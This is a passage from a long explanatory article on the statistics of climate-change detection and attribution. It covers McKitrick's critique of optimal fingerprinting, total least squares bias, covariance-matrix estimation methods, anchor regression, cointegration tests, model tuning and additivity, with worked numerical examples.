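The ozone example shows a more ordinary weakness, which is that noise can hide a missing cause. With noise of 0.1°C in each layer, fitting greenhouse gases alone gives an r² of 10.3, above the limit of 6.0, so the fit fails the test. With noise of 0.2°C, r² falls to 2.6 and the fit passes, although the scaling factor is still 1.26. If the omitted cause had exactly the same pattern as greenhouse gases, it would leave no trace in the residuals at any noise level. Least squares always makes the weighted residuals uncorrelated with the fitted patterns, so the omitted causes that bias a scaling factor most, for their size, are also the hardest to detect in the residuals.

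Chen and colleagues consider the test valid for checking whether the covariance of the simulated noise agrees with that of the observations, and Sippel and colleagues describe its routine use the same way. McKitrick singles out as far-reaching the sentence that a pass leaves "no explicit reason to distrust uncertainty estimates", but even that sentence concerns the size of the uncertainty, not bias. Allen told the newspaper that McKitrick had greatly overstated the test's importance. McKitrick answered that researchers in this field had used no other test of the kind. If he is right, the test works for its limited purpose, but the second Gauss–Markov condition mostly goes unchecked.

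### From a flawed proof to the IPCC's conclusions

McKitrick's claims about the IPCC go further than his claims about the method. He writes that its growing confidence since 2001 rests mainly on studies that use Allen and Tett's approach, and that there is no basis for treating those results as robust. He allows that they "might by chance have been correct" or might be completely wrong, but objects that nobody can tell which.

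Allen mainly replied that fully addressing the issues might have made some difference 20 years earlier, when the signal was weak, but that the signal is now much stronger whichever technique researchers use. He also said that newer methods had replaced the 1999 one, and compared the critique to telling people to stop driving because of a newly found fault in the Model T Ford. McKitrick responded that the IPCC's 2021 assessment still relied on many papers that use optimal fingerprinting, and that the newer methods had the same problems. He wanted Allen and Tett to concede the errors or rebut the critique. They had not submitted a formal reply when he wrote about his third paper, two and a half years after the critique appeared.

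McKitrick has the stronger argument on the narrow question, because a replacement method doesn't correct a mistaken proof, especially if it repeats the proof's assumptions. Allen's argument is stronger on how large the consequences are. An interval that only just excludes zero can depend on every assumption in the calculation. But the upper-atmosphere signal that Santer and colleagues found would still be detectable if the noise estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, and they found it by plain projection, without a regression.

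Two outside experts disagreed about how much the critique matters. Aurélien Ribes, a French attribution researcher, had seen an earlier version and did not expect it to change attribution results very much. He called some findings, such as those for global mean temperature, "very robust", and said that some of his own work did not depend on fingerprinting. Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, thought McKitrick was right, many fingerprint papers were wrong, and researchers would have to redo them. He added that this did not mean greenhouse gases weren't responsible for climate change.

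McKitrick anticipates the objection that other methods also find a greenhouse effect. He answers that the IPCC had called those methods weaker evidence of causation, and that they depend even more on climate models being right. That may be true of some statistical studies of global temperature over time, but it applies less easily to the cooling of the upper stratosphere, where the expected direction of change follows from measured properties of carbon dioxide and ozone.

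### How total least squares can overshoot

McKitrick's second criticism is that total least squares, the remedy for noisy predictions, often overcorrects. He does accept that ordinary least squares can make scaling factors too small.

A small example reproduces the effect. Suppose there is one cause, its true scaling factor is 1, and its predicted changes have an average square of 1. The noise in the observations has a variance of 0.25. With many observations, ordinary least squares divides the average product of prediction and observation by the average squared prediction. Total least squares gives

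β̂ = [A + √(A² + 4δB²)] ÷ 2B

where B is the average product and δ is the noise variance in the observations divided by that in the predictions. A is the average squared observation minus δ times the average squared prediction. The researcher has to supply δ.

| Case | Noise variance in predictions | Ordinary least squares | Total least squares, δ assumed to be 1 | Total least squares, correct δ |
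|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Less noise in predictions | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| More noise in predictions | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Equal noise, a cause left out | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Less noise in predictions, a cause left out | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 1.09 |

The omitted cause in the last two rows has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to the predicted pattern. In the fourth row, the average squared observation is 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, the average squared prediction is 1.25, and B is 1. A is therefore 0.5, and the formula gives 1.28.

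This omission does not affect ordinary least squares, because all the extra scatter is in the observations, where the method assumes it to be. Total least squares divides the scatter between observations and predictions, so it treats part of the omitted cause as noise in the predictions. Correcting for this nonexistent noise makes the line too steep.

The omission in the fourth row makes the residuals nearly twice as large as expected from noise alone, and with 30 observations the residual consistency test would usually catch that. A smaller omitted cause could pass the test and still bias the factor slightly.

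### McKitrick's simulations

McKitrick tested the two methods on simulated data for 200 locations between the North and South Poles. He generated two uncorrelated patterns, one for human influence and one for natural influence, and added noise to both. The simulated observations contained the human pattern multiplied by 0, 0.5 or 1, plus half the natural pattern and random noise. In some versions he also added a cause that the regression left out, either unrelated to the human pattern or partly correlated with it. He ran each of the nine resulting versions 20,000 times.

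In the first set of runs, total least squares gave much more widely scattered estimates than ordinary least squares. Its estimates centred on zero when the human influence was zero and the regression included every cause, but they were too high on average when the influence was real. Ordinary least squares estimates were too low when the influence was real, except where an omitted, correlated cause raised them. When McKitrick reduced the noise in the predicted patterns, the ordinary least squares estimates moved closer to the true value unless the regression left out a correlated cause. The total least squares estimates did not improve, and they got slightly worse when a cause was omitted. When the patterns and observations were equally noisy, total least squares was unbiased if the regression included every cause and too high if one was missing.

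The failure to improve is less damaging than it sounds, because his calculation still assumed equal noise after he had made the patterns less noisy. The fourth column of the table shows the same mistake, with the estimate rising from 1.28 to 1.41. Using the correct ratio brings it down to 1.09. A fingerprint study that averages five runs and adjusts δ accordingly is using the correct ratio, provided that its model has realistic noise.

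In his third paper, McKitrick dropped the assumption that the patterns are uncorrelated. He found that the human and natural patterns in an earlier generation of climate models were always negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.6. With such correlations, total least squares usually overstated the human factor even when the regression left nothing out, and it could do so when the true influence was zero. That would produce false detections. McKitrick concludes that 20 years of detection claims are "likely meaningless" unless the researchers checked that the method was suitable or confirmed the result another way.

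Some of the bias remained even when the noise ratio was 1, as assumed. This is puzzling, because McKitrick had earlier cited a proof by the statistician Leon Gleser that the estimate converges on the true value in that case. The limited sample size may explain the remaining bias.

### Is the noise ratio known?

Two climate journals rejected the third paper before Environmetrics, a statistics journal, accepted it. The main objection was that researchers do know the ratio. According to one referee, the noise in an averaged pattern is always the noise in the observations divided by the square root of the number of runs. McKitrick answered that this holds only if a single run is exactly as noisy as the real climate. Another reviewer agreed that the ratio might be unknown, but said that statisticians had long known that the method is unreliable in that case and that McKitrick offered no solution.

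Statisticians now write the uncertain quantity into the method. *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a total least squares formula that, for a single cause, minimises

weighted squared mismatch ÷ (1 + s²β²/n)

where n is the number of runs averaged and s is a multiplier for how variable the model is compared with the real climate. The referee's position amounts to setting s at 1. The 2026 paper instead requires a consistent estimate of s, which supports McKitrick's view that nobody can take the value for granted. It also undercuts his description of the choice as arbitrary, since researchers can try to estimate it from data outside the regression.

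The choice of s matters less with more runs, because s² is divided by n. In the example without an omitted cause, suppose the model's noise is 50% larger than the real noise but the researcher sets s to 1. The estimated scaling factor is then too low, at 0.86 from a single run and 0.95 from an average of five. If the model's noise were smaller than the real noise, setting s to 1 would make the estimate too high.

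A single multiplier may not be enough, because measurement errors and errors in a climate model's response need not follow the pattern of internal variability. Hannart, Ribes and Naveau (2014) point out in *Optimal fingerprinting under multiple sources of uncertainty* that researchers usually use total least squares when all the errors share the same covariance. In 2014 the climate literature had no ready procedure for the general case, where the covariances can differ.

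McKitrick prefers instrumental variables, the usual remedy in economics. This technique uses a second variable that is related to the true signal but not to the noise. In the small example, that variable could be a separate run of the same climate model, because it contains the same signal with different weather. Dividing the average product of the second run and the observations by the average product of the two runs gives 1.00 in every row of the table and doesn't require knowing δ. The method would still fail if an omitted cause resembled the signal. McKitrick said he had tried it on fingerprint data but had not yet written up the results.

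He also proposes a simpler check, repeating the analysis with ordinary least squares and distrusting any detection that disappears. In his third paper's simulations, that method's estimates were right on average when the true influence was zero and too small when it was positive. A detection that also appears with ordinary least squares is therefore unlikely to come from the correction for noisy patterns, though an omitted cause could still produce it.

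Others have replaced total least squares. In *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations Reaffirms Anthropogenic Effect*, accepted in December 2024, Li, Wang and colleagues estimate the scaling factors by solving equations that allow for noise in the predicted patterns. Three of the four authors work in university mathematics or statistics departments. They again found a human effect on global warming, so that finding does not depend on the estimator McKitrick criticises.

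## How uncertain the noise estimate is

Chen and colleagues' defence of optimal fingerprinting depends on a good estimate of the covariance matrix of internal variability, which researchers get from control runs of climate models. If the runs are too short, the estimate will be poor even with a perfect model. It will also be wrong if the model has the wrong amount of variability, and longer runs won't fix that. Since about 2020 statisticians have made good progress with the shortage of simulated years, but model errors are harder to deal with.

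### A few hundred samples for 37,950 numbers

Suppose a study uses ten-year average temperatures from 25 regions over 110 years. That makes 275 temperatures, so the covariance matrix has 275 rows and 275 columns. Half of it mirrors the other half, which leaves 37,950 different variances and covariances to estimate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Regularized Fingerprinting in Detection and Attribution of Climate Change with Weight Matrix* that climate models can supply a few hundred samples at most, each a stretch of control run as long as the record. Two hundred samples would contain 55,000 temperatures, fewer than two for each variance or covariance to be estimated.

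Finer maps make the shortage of control data worse. *Bayesian Quantification of Covariance Matrix Estimation Uncertainty in Optimal Fingerprinting* (Baugh and McKinnon, 2022) uses maps with 2,592 grid points, which need a covariance matrix of about 3.4 million different numbers. The largest set of control data from any one model had 66 maps.

Researchers can get more samples by pooling models. In *Improving the estimation of human climate influence by selecting appropriate forcing simulations* (2021), Li, Wang and colleagues combined control runs from every available model with the differences between forced runs of the same model, which share the same forcing and so differ only through internal variability. But pooling ignores differences between models, and some models have far more internal variability than others.

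With fewer than 275 samples, the 275-row matrix has no inverse. With somewhat more than 275, the inverse exists but is very inaccurate. Suppose the true noise is independent and has a variance of 1 everywhere, so every noise pattern also has a variance of 1. Standard results for large random matrices then give the figures in this table for a regression with one exactly known predicted pattern.

| Control-run samples | Simulated years | Range of estimated variances | Reported standard error ÷ actual | 95% intervals that contain the true value |
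|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44,000 | 0.03 to 3.3 | 0.31 | 46% |
| 550 | 60,500 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 2,750 | 302,500 | 0.47 to 1.7 | 0.90 | 92% |
| 27,500 | 3,025,000 | 0.81 to 1.2 | 0.99 | 95% |

With 400 samples, the quietest pattern appears to have a variance of 0.03, so the regression gives it about 34 times the weight it should have. Even 300,000 simulated years would leave some variance estimates wrong by a factor of two.

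### Why the intervals come out too narrow

The usual formula for the variance of the scaling factors, (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹, is correct only if C is the true covariance matrix. If researchers weight the data with some other table, W, the actual variance is

(XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWCWX(XᵀWX)⁻¹.

This reduces to the short formula when W is the inverse of C. If researchers put an estimated matrix into the short formula, the interval is too narrow for two reasons. The weights are not optimal, so more noise gets into the scaling factor, and the estimated matrix understates the noise in the most heavily weighted patterns. With 550 samples, the actual standard error is 1.41 times the best achievable value, but the reported one is 0.71 times that value. The scaling factor is still right on average, as it was with the wrong weights in McKitrick's dispute.

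Using one set of control runs to choose the weights and another to measure the noise should remove most of the second mistake, though it leaves fewer runs for each job. *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution* (Li and Li, 2025) reports that in many cases intervals built from two samples still contain the true value less often than they should. Total least squares also uses the estimated matrix to correct for noise in the predicted patterns, so an error in the matrix affects that correction too.

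The table exaggerates the problem in published studies, because climate researchers don't invert the raw matrix. In 2020, Li and colleagues tested a more realistic case. They generated artificial observations of 275 temperatures in which the true scaling factors were 1, estimated the matrix from 50 to 400 artificial control runs, and applied a standard repair to it. They repeated each test 1,000 times. In the worst cases, only about 70% of the 95% intervals contained the true value, when 95% of them should have.

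The IPCC's main estimate of human-caused warming is less exposed to this problem, because Gillett and colleagues reduced the observations to 34 global averages, which left a matrix with only 595 different numbers. Their intervals for greenhouse warming did well in their own test on simulations. Studies of regional patterns need much larger matrices.

### Shrinking the estimate

Apart from truncation to the leading patterns, the oldest remedy is to regularise the estimated noise covariance matrix. The usual method, linear shrinkage, blends the estimate with a simpler matrix in which the noise is independent and equally large everywhere. This raises the smallest estimated variances and lowers the largest.

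In the earlier two-region example, the two noise patterns had true variances of 1.8 and 0.2, but a short control run gave an estimate of 0.05 for the second. The resulting filter had a true signal-to-noise ratio of 1.92, but researchers using the estimated variances would have calculated 3.54. Blending 90% of the estimated matrix with 10% of the simple one changes the estimated variances to 1.71 and 0.14. The true ratio then rises to 2.21, almost the best possible value of 2.24, and the calculated ratio falls to 2.50.

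The blend nearly corrects the weights, but the calculated ratio is still too high. Linear shrinkage usually has the same result in practice. Researchers choose the blend that brings the whole matrix closest to the truth, then treat it as if it were the true matrix. The 70% figure comes from intervals calculated this way.

### Aiming at the scaling factors

A matrix can be fairly accurate overall and still give poor weights for the patterns that matter. In 2020, Li and colleagues therefore chose weights to minimise the uncertainty of the scaling factors. Their method adjusts each estimated variance by its own amount, whereas linear shrinkage pulls them all towards the average at the same rate. When the simulated noise had an irregular structure, the spread of the scaling factors was over 10% smaller than with linear shrinkage, but the two methods performed about equally well when the structure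 was simple.

Even with better weights, the intervals were too narrow, so the researchers corrected them with a bootstrap. They simulated new data sets from their own fitted values, counted how often the intervals missed the true value, and widened the intervals until they missed at the intended rate. This worked well except when there were only 50 control runs and the noise was irregular, because the simulated data sets were then also based on a poorly estimated matrix.

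Li and Li went back to linear shrinkage but chose the amount of shrinkage that minimises the uncertainty of the scaling factors. They also derived a variance formula that allows for the error in the matrix, so their method needs no bootstrap. In their simulations with 275 temperatures and 50 control runs, which they describe as a typical number, about 91% of the 95% intervals for human influence contained the true value. The bootstrap correction needed about 100 control runs to reach the intended 95% with the 2020 weights and about 200 with ordinary linear shrinkage. The theory behind the new formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, that the numbers of temperatures and control runs are both large, and that the models have the same internal variability as the real climate.

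### Treating the matrix as unknown

A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of possible covariance matrices, revises their probabilities using the control runs, and averages the results over all of them. The uncertainty of the scaling factor then includes uncertainty about the noise, without a separate correction.

An earlier Bayesian method, published by Matthias Katzfuss and colleagues in 2017, treated the number of noise patterns and the strength of each as unknown, but it took the patterns themselves from the control runs and treated them as exact. Baugh and McKinnon replaced them with a standard set of mathematical patterns on a sphere, running from broad to fine. These patterns don't have to be estimated from simulations, and only the strength of the noise in each one is uncertain.

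Baugh and McKinnon tested their method on climate model simulations in which they knew the true answer. Its intervals contained that answer at closer to the stated rate than intervals from methods based on estimated patterns. With real temperature trends from 1990 to 2015, the new method detected human-caused warming with more confidence, and the result depended less on the choice of climate model. They fitted a single pattern for all the historical forcings together, so their analysis doesn't separate greenhouse gases from aerosols. Bayesian methods in general also take a lot of computing, and their results can depend on the range of matrices assumed at the start.

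### Estimating fewer numbers

The estimating-equations method, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating most of the noise covariance matrix. It assumes that internal variability behaves consistently throughout the record, so the noise in two regions is related in the same way in the 1950s as in the 2010s.

Li and colleagues used it on global temperatures from 1951 to 2020, divided into 54 large grid boxes and 13 five-year averages. Removing gaps left 696 temperatures. A full matrix would have 242,556 different numbers, but the 29 control simulations supplied only 181 samples of 70 years. Under the assumption, the weights require only the relations between the 54 boxes at one time, which is 1,485 numbers. Each 70-year sample also provides 13 maps instead of one, which gives more than 2,300 maps for estimating these numbers.

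The weights leave out the correlation between noise in one five-year period and the next. This would waste information if researchers knew the full matrix, but they can only estimate it, and in Ma and colleagues' tests the cruder weights were more accurate than total least squares with an estimated full matrix. The intervals do account for this correlation, because the researchers build them by substituting pieces of control run for the leftover noise.

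### Letting models and the real climate differ

All these remedies deal with a shortage of samples. Most, like the simulations that test them, also assume that model noise and real noise have the same covariance matrix. The estimating equations relax this assumption slightly by allowing the model's noise to have the same pattern as the real noise but a different overall size. Ma and colleagues found that the usual assumption of equal size failed in many regions.

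*Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*, dated August 2026, combines that idea with a more flexible form of shrinkage. It estimates the size of the models' noise from the differences between forced runs of the same experiment, and the size of the real noise from the regression residuals. Comparing the two gives an inflation factor, which is above 1 if the models vary too much.

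In tests with 624 temperatures and 200 to 800 control runs, 85 to 91% of the new shrinkage method's nominal 90% intervals contained the true value. Linear shrinkage with the same estimated factors did about as well, at 86 to 91%. When the simulated noise had the kind of structure that suits the new method, its intervals were sometimes much shorter, for example 0.10 wide instead of 0.17 with 400 control runs. With the other structure, the two methods' intervals were about equally long.

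*Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*, from September 2026, also allows different amounts of variability, but assumes that a few large patterns, such as El Niño, account for most of the relations between places, and treats everything else as independent noise of equal size. This is a strong assumption, though a few patterns in the control runs have far larger variances than the rest.

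Yan Li, now at Auburn University, co-wrote the 2020 paper, the 2025 papers on linear shrinkage and estimating equations, and both 2026 papers. Much of the evidence for these methods therefore comes from one small group of statisticians testing its own work on artificial data.

### Which results change

All of these methods detect human influence on global temperature. Their results differ much more on natural influence and on whether the models predict the right size of human influence.

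Li and colleagues analysed the same global data using both estimating equations and the older shrinkage method that Gillett and colleagues had used. The best estimates were close, but the older method gave narrower intervals. Only the older method detected a natural influence between 1951 and 2020. Its results also implied that the models greatly exaggerate the effect of aerosols, whereas the estimating equations gave an effect consistent with the predicted size. The researchers point out that one analysis of real data can't establish which intervals are more accurate. They prefer the wider ones because of the simulation tests.

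In degrees, the estimating equations give 1.01 to 1.25°C of human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2020, which agrees well with earlier work. Greenhouse gases contributed 1.70 to 2.11°C and aerosols −0.89 to −0.42°C. That greenhouse range overlaps the 1.2 to 1.9°C from Gillett and colleagues only at its lower end. The newer study used a warmer temperature record, eight models instead of 13, and regional detail, so the difference may not come from the statistical method. But if changing the data and models can shift the range this much, the estimate is less precise than the range's width suggests.

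The regional results are more mixed. Using estimating equations with separate patterns for human and natural causes, the researchers detected human influence in 37 of 38 regions, all except New Zealand. They had already dropped three South American regions because the estimates there were unstable. They detected natural influence only around Mexico, in the Sahara and in northern Australia. In northeastern North America, the Russian Arctic, the Tibetan Plateau and the South American monsoon region, the models significantly overestimated the human effect. When the researchers separated greenhouse gases from aerosols, they still detected greenhouse warming in most regions but usually not aerosol cooling. In the South American monsoon region, they then detected no influence from greenhouse gases, aerosols or natural causes.

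The result for the Northern Hemisphere depends heavily on the noise estimate. Li and Li's 2025 analysis, which assumed equal variability, indicated that the models overestimate the hemisphere's response to human influence. The August 2026 method used the same temperature data set, model generation and years, but allowed the amounts of variability to differ. It gave an interval entirely above 1, which means the models underestimate the response. It also detected a natural influence both globally and in the hemisphere. Both analyses detected human influence in every region they tested, so they disagree only about its size.

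The 2026 analysis found that models exaggerate internal variability in most of the regions it covered. The inflation factor was close to 1 in western North America but about 1.75 in central North America, so a single factor for a whole continent is a rough approximation. The regression passed a residual consistency test in the three smallest regions but narrowly failed it for the globe, the Northern Hemisphere, its middle latitudes and Eurasia. Those failures are hard to interpret because, when researchers had to estimate the inflation factors in simulations, the test rejected a correct model about 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

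### Slow swings that models might miss

If models exaggerate variability, the usual detection tests are too cautious. But a single inflation factor averages over hundreds of noise patterns, many local or short-lived, so a model can exaggerate most of them and still underestimate the few slow, worldwide swings that look most like forced warming. The regression residuals are a poor place to look for such a swing, because the regression may have attributed part of it to one of the listed causes.

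Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust detection of forced warming* that it is hard to tell from the thermometer record how large the slow natural swings are. The record is short, it is affected by changing forcings, and it contains errors from changes in measurement methods, which can look like these swings. Some studies of the record agree with the models, while others suggest the models have too little slow variability, especially in the Atlantic and Pacific.

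The standard deviation of 40-year temperature trends in control runs also differs between models, by up to a factor of ten. The world warmed by 0.76°C from 1980 to 2019, which is at least five standard deviations in the less variable models but only about two in some of the most variable ones.

Sippel and colleagues looked for a fingerprint that would give nearly the same answer whichever models were right. Two places are enough to illustrate the principle. Suppose forced warming raises the temperature of both by 1°C, while a slow natural swing warms the first by a and the second by a/2. Each place also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1°C.

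| Weights for the two places | Forced warming | Effect of the slow swing | Other noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.75a | 0.71 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5a | 1.00 |
| −1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.24 |

The last set of weights removes the swing completely, so it no longer matters whether a model's value for a is too small. However, these weights let through three times as much of the other noise.

Sippel and colleagues found such weights for a world map by using anchor regression to estimate each model's forced warming from its temperature maps. Anchor regression minimises the overall error, as ordinary regression does, but also penalises errors that rise and fall with a chosen variable, the anchor. Here the anchor was each run's departure from the average of all runs of the same model, smoothed over ten years. The resulting fingerprint has negative weights in parts of the North Atlantic, the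 eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where temperatures follow these slow swings most closely.

In the first of two experiments, they trained the regression only on models with low variability and tested it on models with high variability. In the second, they doubled or tripled the ten main patterns of slow variability in every control run. The table compares one version of their fingerprint with plain global average temperature, and gives the minimum shares of the 1980–2019 warming at the 95% confidence level.

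| | Global average temperature | Anchor regression |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in a typical chance trend, from low- to high-variability models | 82% | 43% |
| Minimum share due to external forcing, typical model | 76% | 85% |
| Minimum share, most variable model | About 10% | About 56% |

A rough calculation reproduces the 76%. In an average model of the older generation, 40-year trends that arise by chance have a standard deviation of about 0.11°C. They would exceed 1.65 standard deviations, or 0.18°C, only 5% of the time. Subtracting that from the 0.76°C of warming leaves 0.58°C, or 76%.

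When the slow patterns were doubled, global average temperature no longer passed a two-standard-deviation test against the most variable models. The anchor fingerprint passed against every model, and against at least 90% of them when the patterns were tripled. The fingerprint's best estimate of the forced warming was 0.8°C, slightly more than the observed 0.76°C, so internal variability had probably offset a little of the warming.

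This largely answers Katzav's complaint about how attribution studies treat internal variability. More than half of the warming came from external forcing even if the most variable model is the right one. But the method protects only against swings that resemble those in the models. If the real climate had a slow pattern that no model produces, the weights would not be designed to cancel it. Sippel and colleagues reply that comparisons with observations don't suggest that models get the main patterns fundamentally wrong.

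Their fingerprint also measures all external forcing, both natural and human. They rely on other evidence to conclude that people caused most of the forced warming. The sun's influence declined slightly over those decades, and natural forcings would have produced a different pattern of temperature change with height.

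## Whether a good fit shows the cause

Even if researchers knew the covariance matrix of internal variability exactly, a fingerprint regression could fit the observations for the wrong reasons. Any two series that rise over a century will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Modellers may have adjusted their models to reproduce the warming they want to explain. The effects of separate causes may also not add up as the regression assumes.

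### Trends that match by accident

Statisticians have known since the 1920s that a regression can produce a statistically significant result for two unrelated time series, a problem called spurious regression. In 1974 Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed how easily this happens with random walks.

A random walk whose yearly steps have a standard deviation of 0.1°C will typically be 1°C from its starting point after 100 years, and it has no tendency to return. Two independent walks will often each drift in one direction for decades, so one looks like a multiple of the other. An ordinary significance test treats the yearly departures from the fitted line as separate pieces of evidence, although each contains nearly all of the one before. Collecting more years of data doesn't help, because the walks continue to drift.

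A stationary series has a constant average and variance. If each year keeps 60% of the previous year's departure from normal and adds a step of the same size as before, the standard deviation is only 0.125°C, however long the series runs.

Greenhouse gases accumulate in the air, so their forcing resembles a random walk with an upward drift, and both observed and simulated temperatures follow that forcing. In *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?*, Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022) examined whether this undermines fingerprint studies. Stott had co-written the 2003 paper on total least squares, so he was partly checking his own work.

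The risk affects attribution, not detection. A detection test compares the observations with what would be expected in an unforced climate, which would have no lasting trend. In attribution, the regression could divide a real trend wrongly among the causes. An error in a model's forcing history that builds up over the decades would be enough to do this, even with no hidden cause.

A regression between drifting series is reliable if they are cointegrated, meaning that subtracting a fixed multiple of one from the other leaves a stationary series. If the real temperature were 0.8 times the simulated temperature plus weather, subtracting 0.8 times the simulated temperature would leave only weather. If the series are two unrelated random walks, the difference still drifts whatever multiple is subtracted.

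Cummins and colleagues first proved that the standard assumptions of fingerprinting imply cointegration. In the simplest climate model, the temperature is

T(t) = T₀ + F(t)/λ + a stationary remainder.

T₀ is the temperature before any forcing, F is the forcing, and λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. The remainder depends only on how the forcing has changed recently, so it doesn't accumulate. The real and simulated temperatures therefore contain the same drifting series, F, on different scales, and it cancels when the simulated temperature is multiplied by the right factor and subtracted from the real one. If λ is 1.2 for the real climate and 0.8 for the model, that factor is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. A model that is too sensitive still passes the test, as long as its forcing has the right shape over time and the effects of different causes are additive.

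They then tested for cointegration using annual global temperatures from 1880 to 2014 and 13 CMIP6 models. For each model, they fitted two simulated series to the observations, one with all forcings and one with greenhouse gases alone. They regressed each year's change in the residual, the part of the temperature the fit didn't explain, on the residual's value the year before. If the residual tends to return to its average, it usually falls after high values and the coefficient is negative. To reject "no cointegration" at the 1% level, the test statistic had to be below −4.40. The statistics ranged from −6.36 to −8.45, so all 13 models passed. Four other temperature records gave the same results.

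The 13 passes are not independent, because every regression used the same observed weather. The leftovers all have a bump around 1940, for example. The test covers only global average temperature, and it can't separate causes that followed the same course over time, including one that nobody has listed. But the test does make a chance match between unrelated trends a very poor explanation of the fit.

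Cummins and colleagues also used cointegration to calculate uncertainties without control runs, which avoids one of McKitrick's objections. Their best estimates of greenhouse warming between 1880–1899 and 2005–2014 ranged from 0.93 to 1.47°C across 13 models, and 12 of the 13 exceeded the total warming. They caution that the new method still needs thorough testing on simulations where the right answer is known.

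### Models adjusted to fit the past

Tuning a model means adjusting uncertain numbers in it until the results look realistic. For example, clouds are much smaller than a model's grid boxes, so modellers represent them with formulas whose constants are poorly known. Modellers usually aim for a simulated planet that gives off about as much energy as it absorbs when nothing is forcing it. Some also tune to the record of past warming, as the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology has openly done with one of its recent models. Modellers who don't use the record still know roughly how much the world has warmed, and they may look harder for errors in a model that warms too much.

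If modellers tuned their models to match the record and then cited the match as evidence for the cause, the argument would be circular. How much this matters depends on which part of the evidence tuning could change.

| Quantity | Could tuning to past warming change it? | Consequence for a fingerprint regression |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size of the simulated warming | Yes | Small, because the scaling factor corrects it |
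| How close the scaling factor is to 1 | Yes | A factor near 1 is weaker evidence that the model is right |
| Balance between greenhouse warming and aerosol cooling | Yes | Can distort a pattern that combines the two |
| Internal variability | Indirectly, through clouds | Changes the width of the intervals |
| Geographical pattern of warming | Only crudely, because one constant affects many places | Usually limited |
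| Cooling of the upper stratosphere by carbon dioxide | Hardly, because its direction follows from measured absorption | Very small |

If modellers changed a model's predicted greenhouse warming from 1 to 2°C without changing its pattern, the scaling factor from the regression would halve, so the estimated warming due to greenhouse gases would stay the same.

The 15 models Jones and colleagues used show little sign of close tuning to the observed warming. Their simulated warming trends for 1906–2005 ranged from 0.29 to 1.17°C per century, while the observed trend was 0.65°C. If modellers had matched the record by offsetting high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling, the more sensitive models should also have had more cooling from influences other than greenhouse gases. Jones and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two, though their estimates of the cooling were noisy enough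 to hide a weak one. These models predate CMIP6, so the result doesn't rule out closer tuning in later models.

### Do the effects add up?

Additivity means the response to several causes acting together equals the sum of the responses to each acting alone. It fails if one cause changes how strongly the climate responds to another. For example, warming that melts sea ice leaves less ice for further warming to melt.

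In an invented example, a forcing of F watts per square metre changes the temperature by 0.5F + 0.02F². Greenhouse gases contribute +3 watts per square metre and aerosols −1.

| Forcing | Temperature change |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases alone | +1.68°C |
| Aerosols alone | −0.48°C |
| Sum of the two | +1.20°C |
| Both together | +1.08°C |

The 0.12°C difference belongs to neither cause alone, and which cause it is counted under depends on the experiment. Greenhouse-only runs, such as those Jones and colleagues used, would give 1.68°C of greenhouse warming. Subtracting an aerosol-only run from a run with both causes, as Gillett and colleagues did with their models, would give 1.56°C.

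Additivity can be tested directly by making this comparison in a climate model. Cummins and colleagues cite a 2011 study as evidence that additivity is more likely to hold for global temperature than for precipitation. Their result also supports additivity indirectly, because a growing error from interactions between causes should have made the leftovers drift, and they did not.

For a long time, the main argument for the regression equation was that it seemed to work. Lucarini and Chekroun (2022), in *Detecting and Attributing Change in Climate and Complex Systems*, derived it from linear response theory, a branch of statistical physics that predicts how a fluctuating system reacts to a small push. The theory gives the average change at time t as

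sum over causes of ∫ G(t − s) g(s) ds.

Here g(s) is the forcing from one cause at an earlier time s, and the integral adds up its effects over the whole past. G, the Green's function, is the effect that remains t − s years after a brief pulse of forcing. It is zero before the pulse, so no effect comes before its cause.

Adding internal variability to this sum gives the fingerprint regression with every scaling factor equal to 1, provided the model is perfect, the list of causes is complete and the forcings are small enough for their effects to add up. If an estimated factor is well away from 1, at least one of these conditions has failed or chance has moved the estimate.

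Lucarini and Chekroun tested the theory on two climate models. The first calculated temperature at 37 latitudes while carbon dioxide rose for 100 years and aerosols over part of the Northern Hemisphere peaked around year 50. They calculated each fingerprint from runs with only that forcing, then used the two fingerprints to explain 100 runs with both forcings. The scaling factors centred on 1, so the effects were close to additive in this simple model. Both effects were attributable between years 30 and 50. Later, the aerosol effect became hard to distinguish from noise, while the carbon dioxide effect became clearer.

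The second was a three-dimensional model with an ocean. The researchers calculated its fingerprint from a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, then used it to explain 40 runs in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. Attribution was secure after the second decade, again with factors centred on 1. In each test, the fingerprints and the "observations" came from the same model, so the results support the theory but don't show how well any model represents the real climate.

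When causes interact, the equation can include extra fingerprints for the interactions. In the invented example, one of these would be the −0.12°C that appears only when both forcings act. The calculation is still a linear regression, but two causes could require as many as four patterns in addition to the original two, and similar patterns are already hard to separate. Lucarini and Chekroun have not yet tried this extension on a climate model.

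The theory becomes unreliable near a tipping point, where a small push can move part of the climate into a different state. As the tipping point approaches, that part recovers more slowly from disturbances. The effect of a steady push is roughly proportional to the recovery time, so when recovery is slow, a small error in a model's recovery rate causes a large error in its response. If the real system recovers by 50% a year and the model by 52%, the model's response is only 4% too small. If the real rate is 2% and the model's is 4%, the same two-point error halves the response. Researchers use slowing recovery as a warning that a tipping point may be near.

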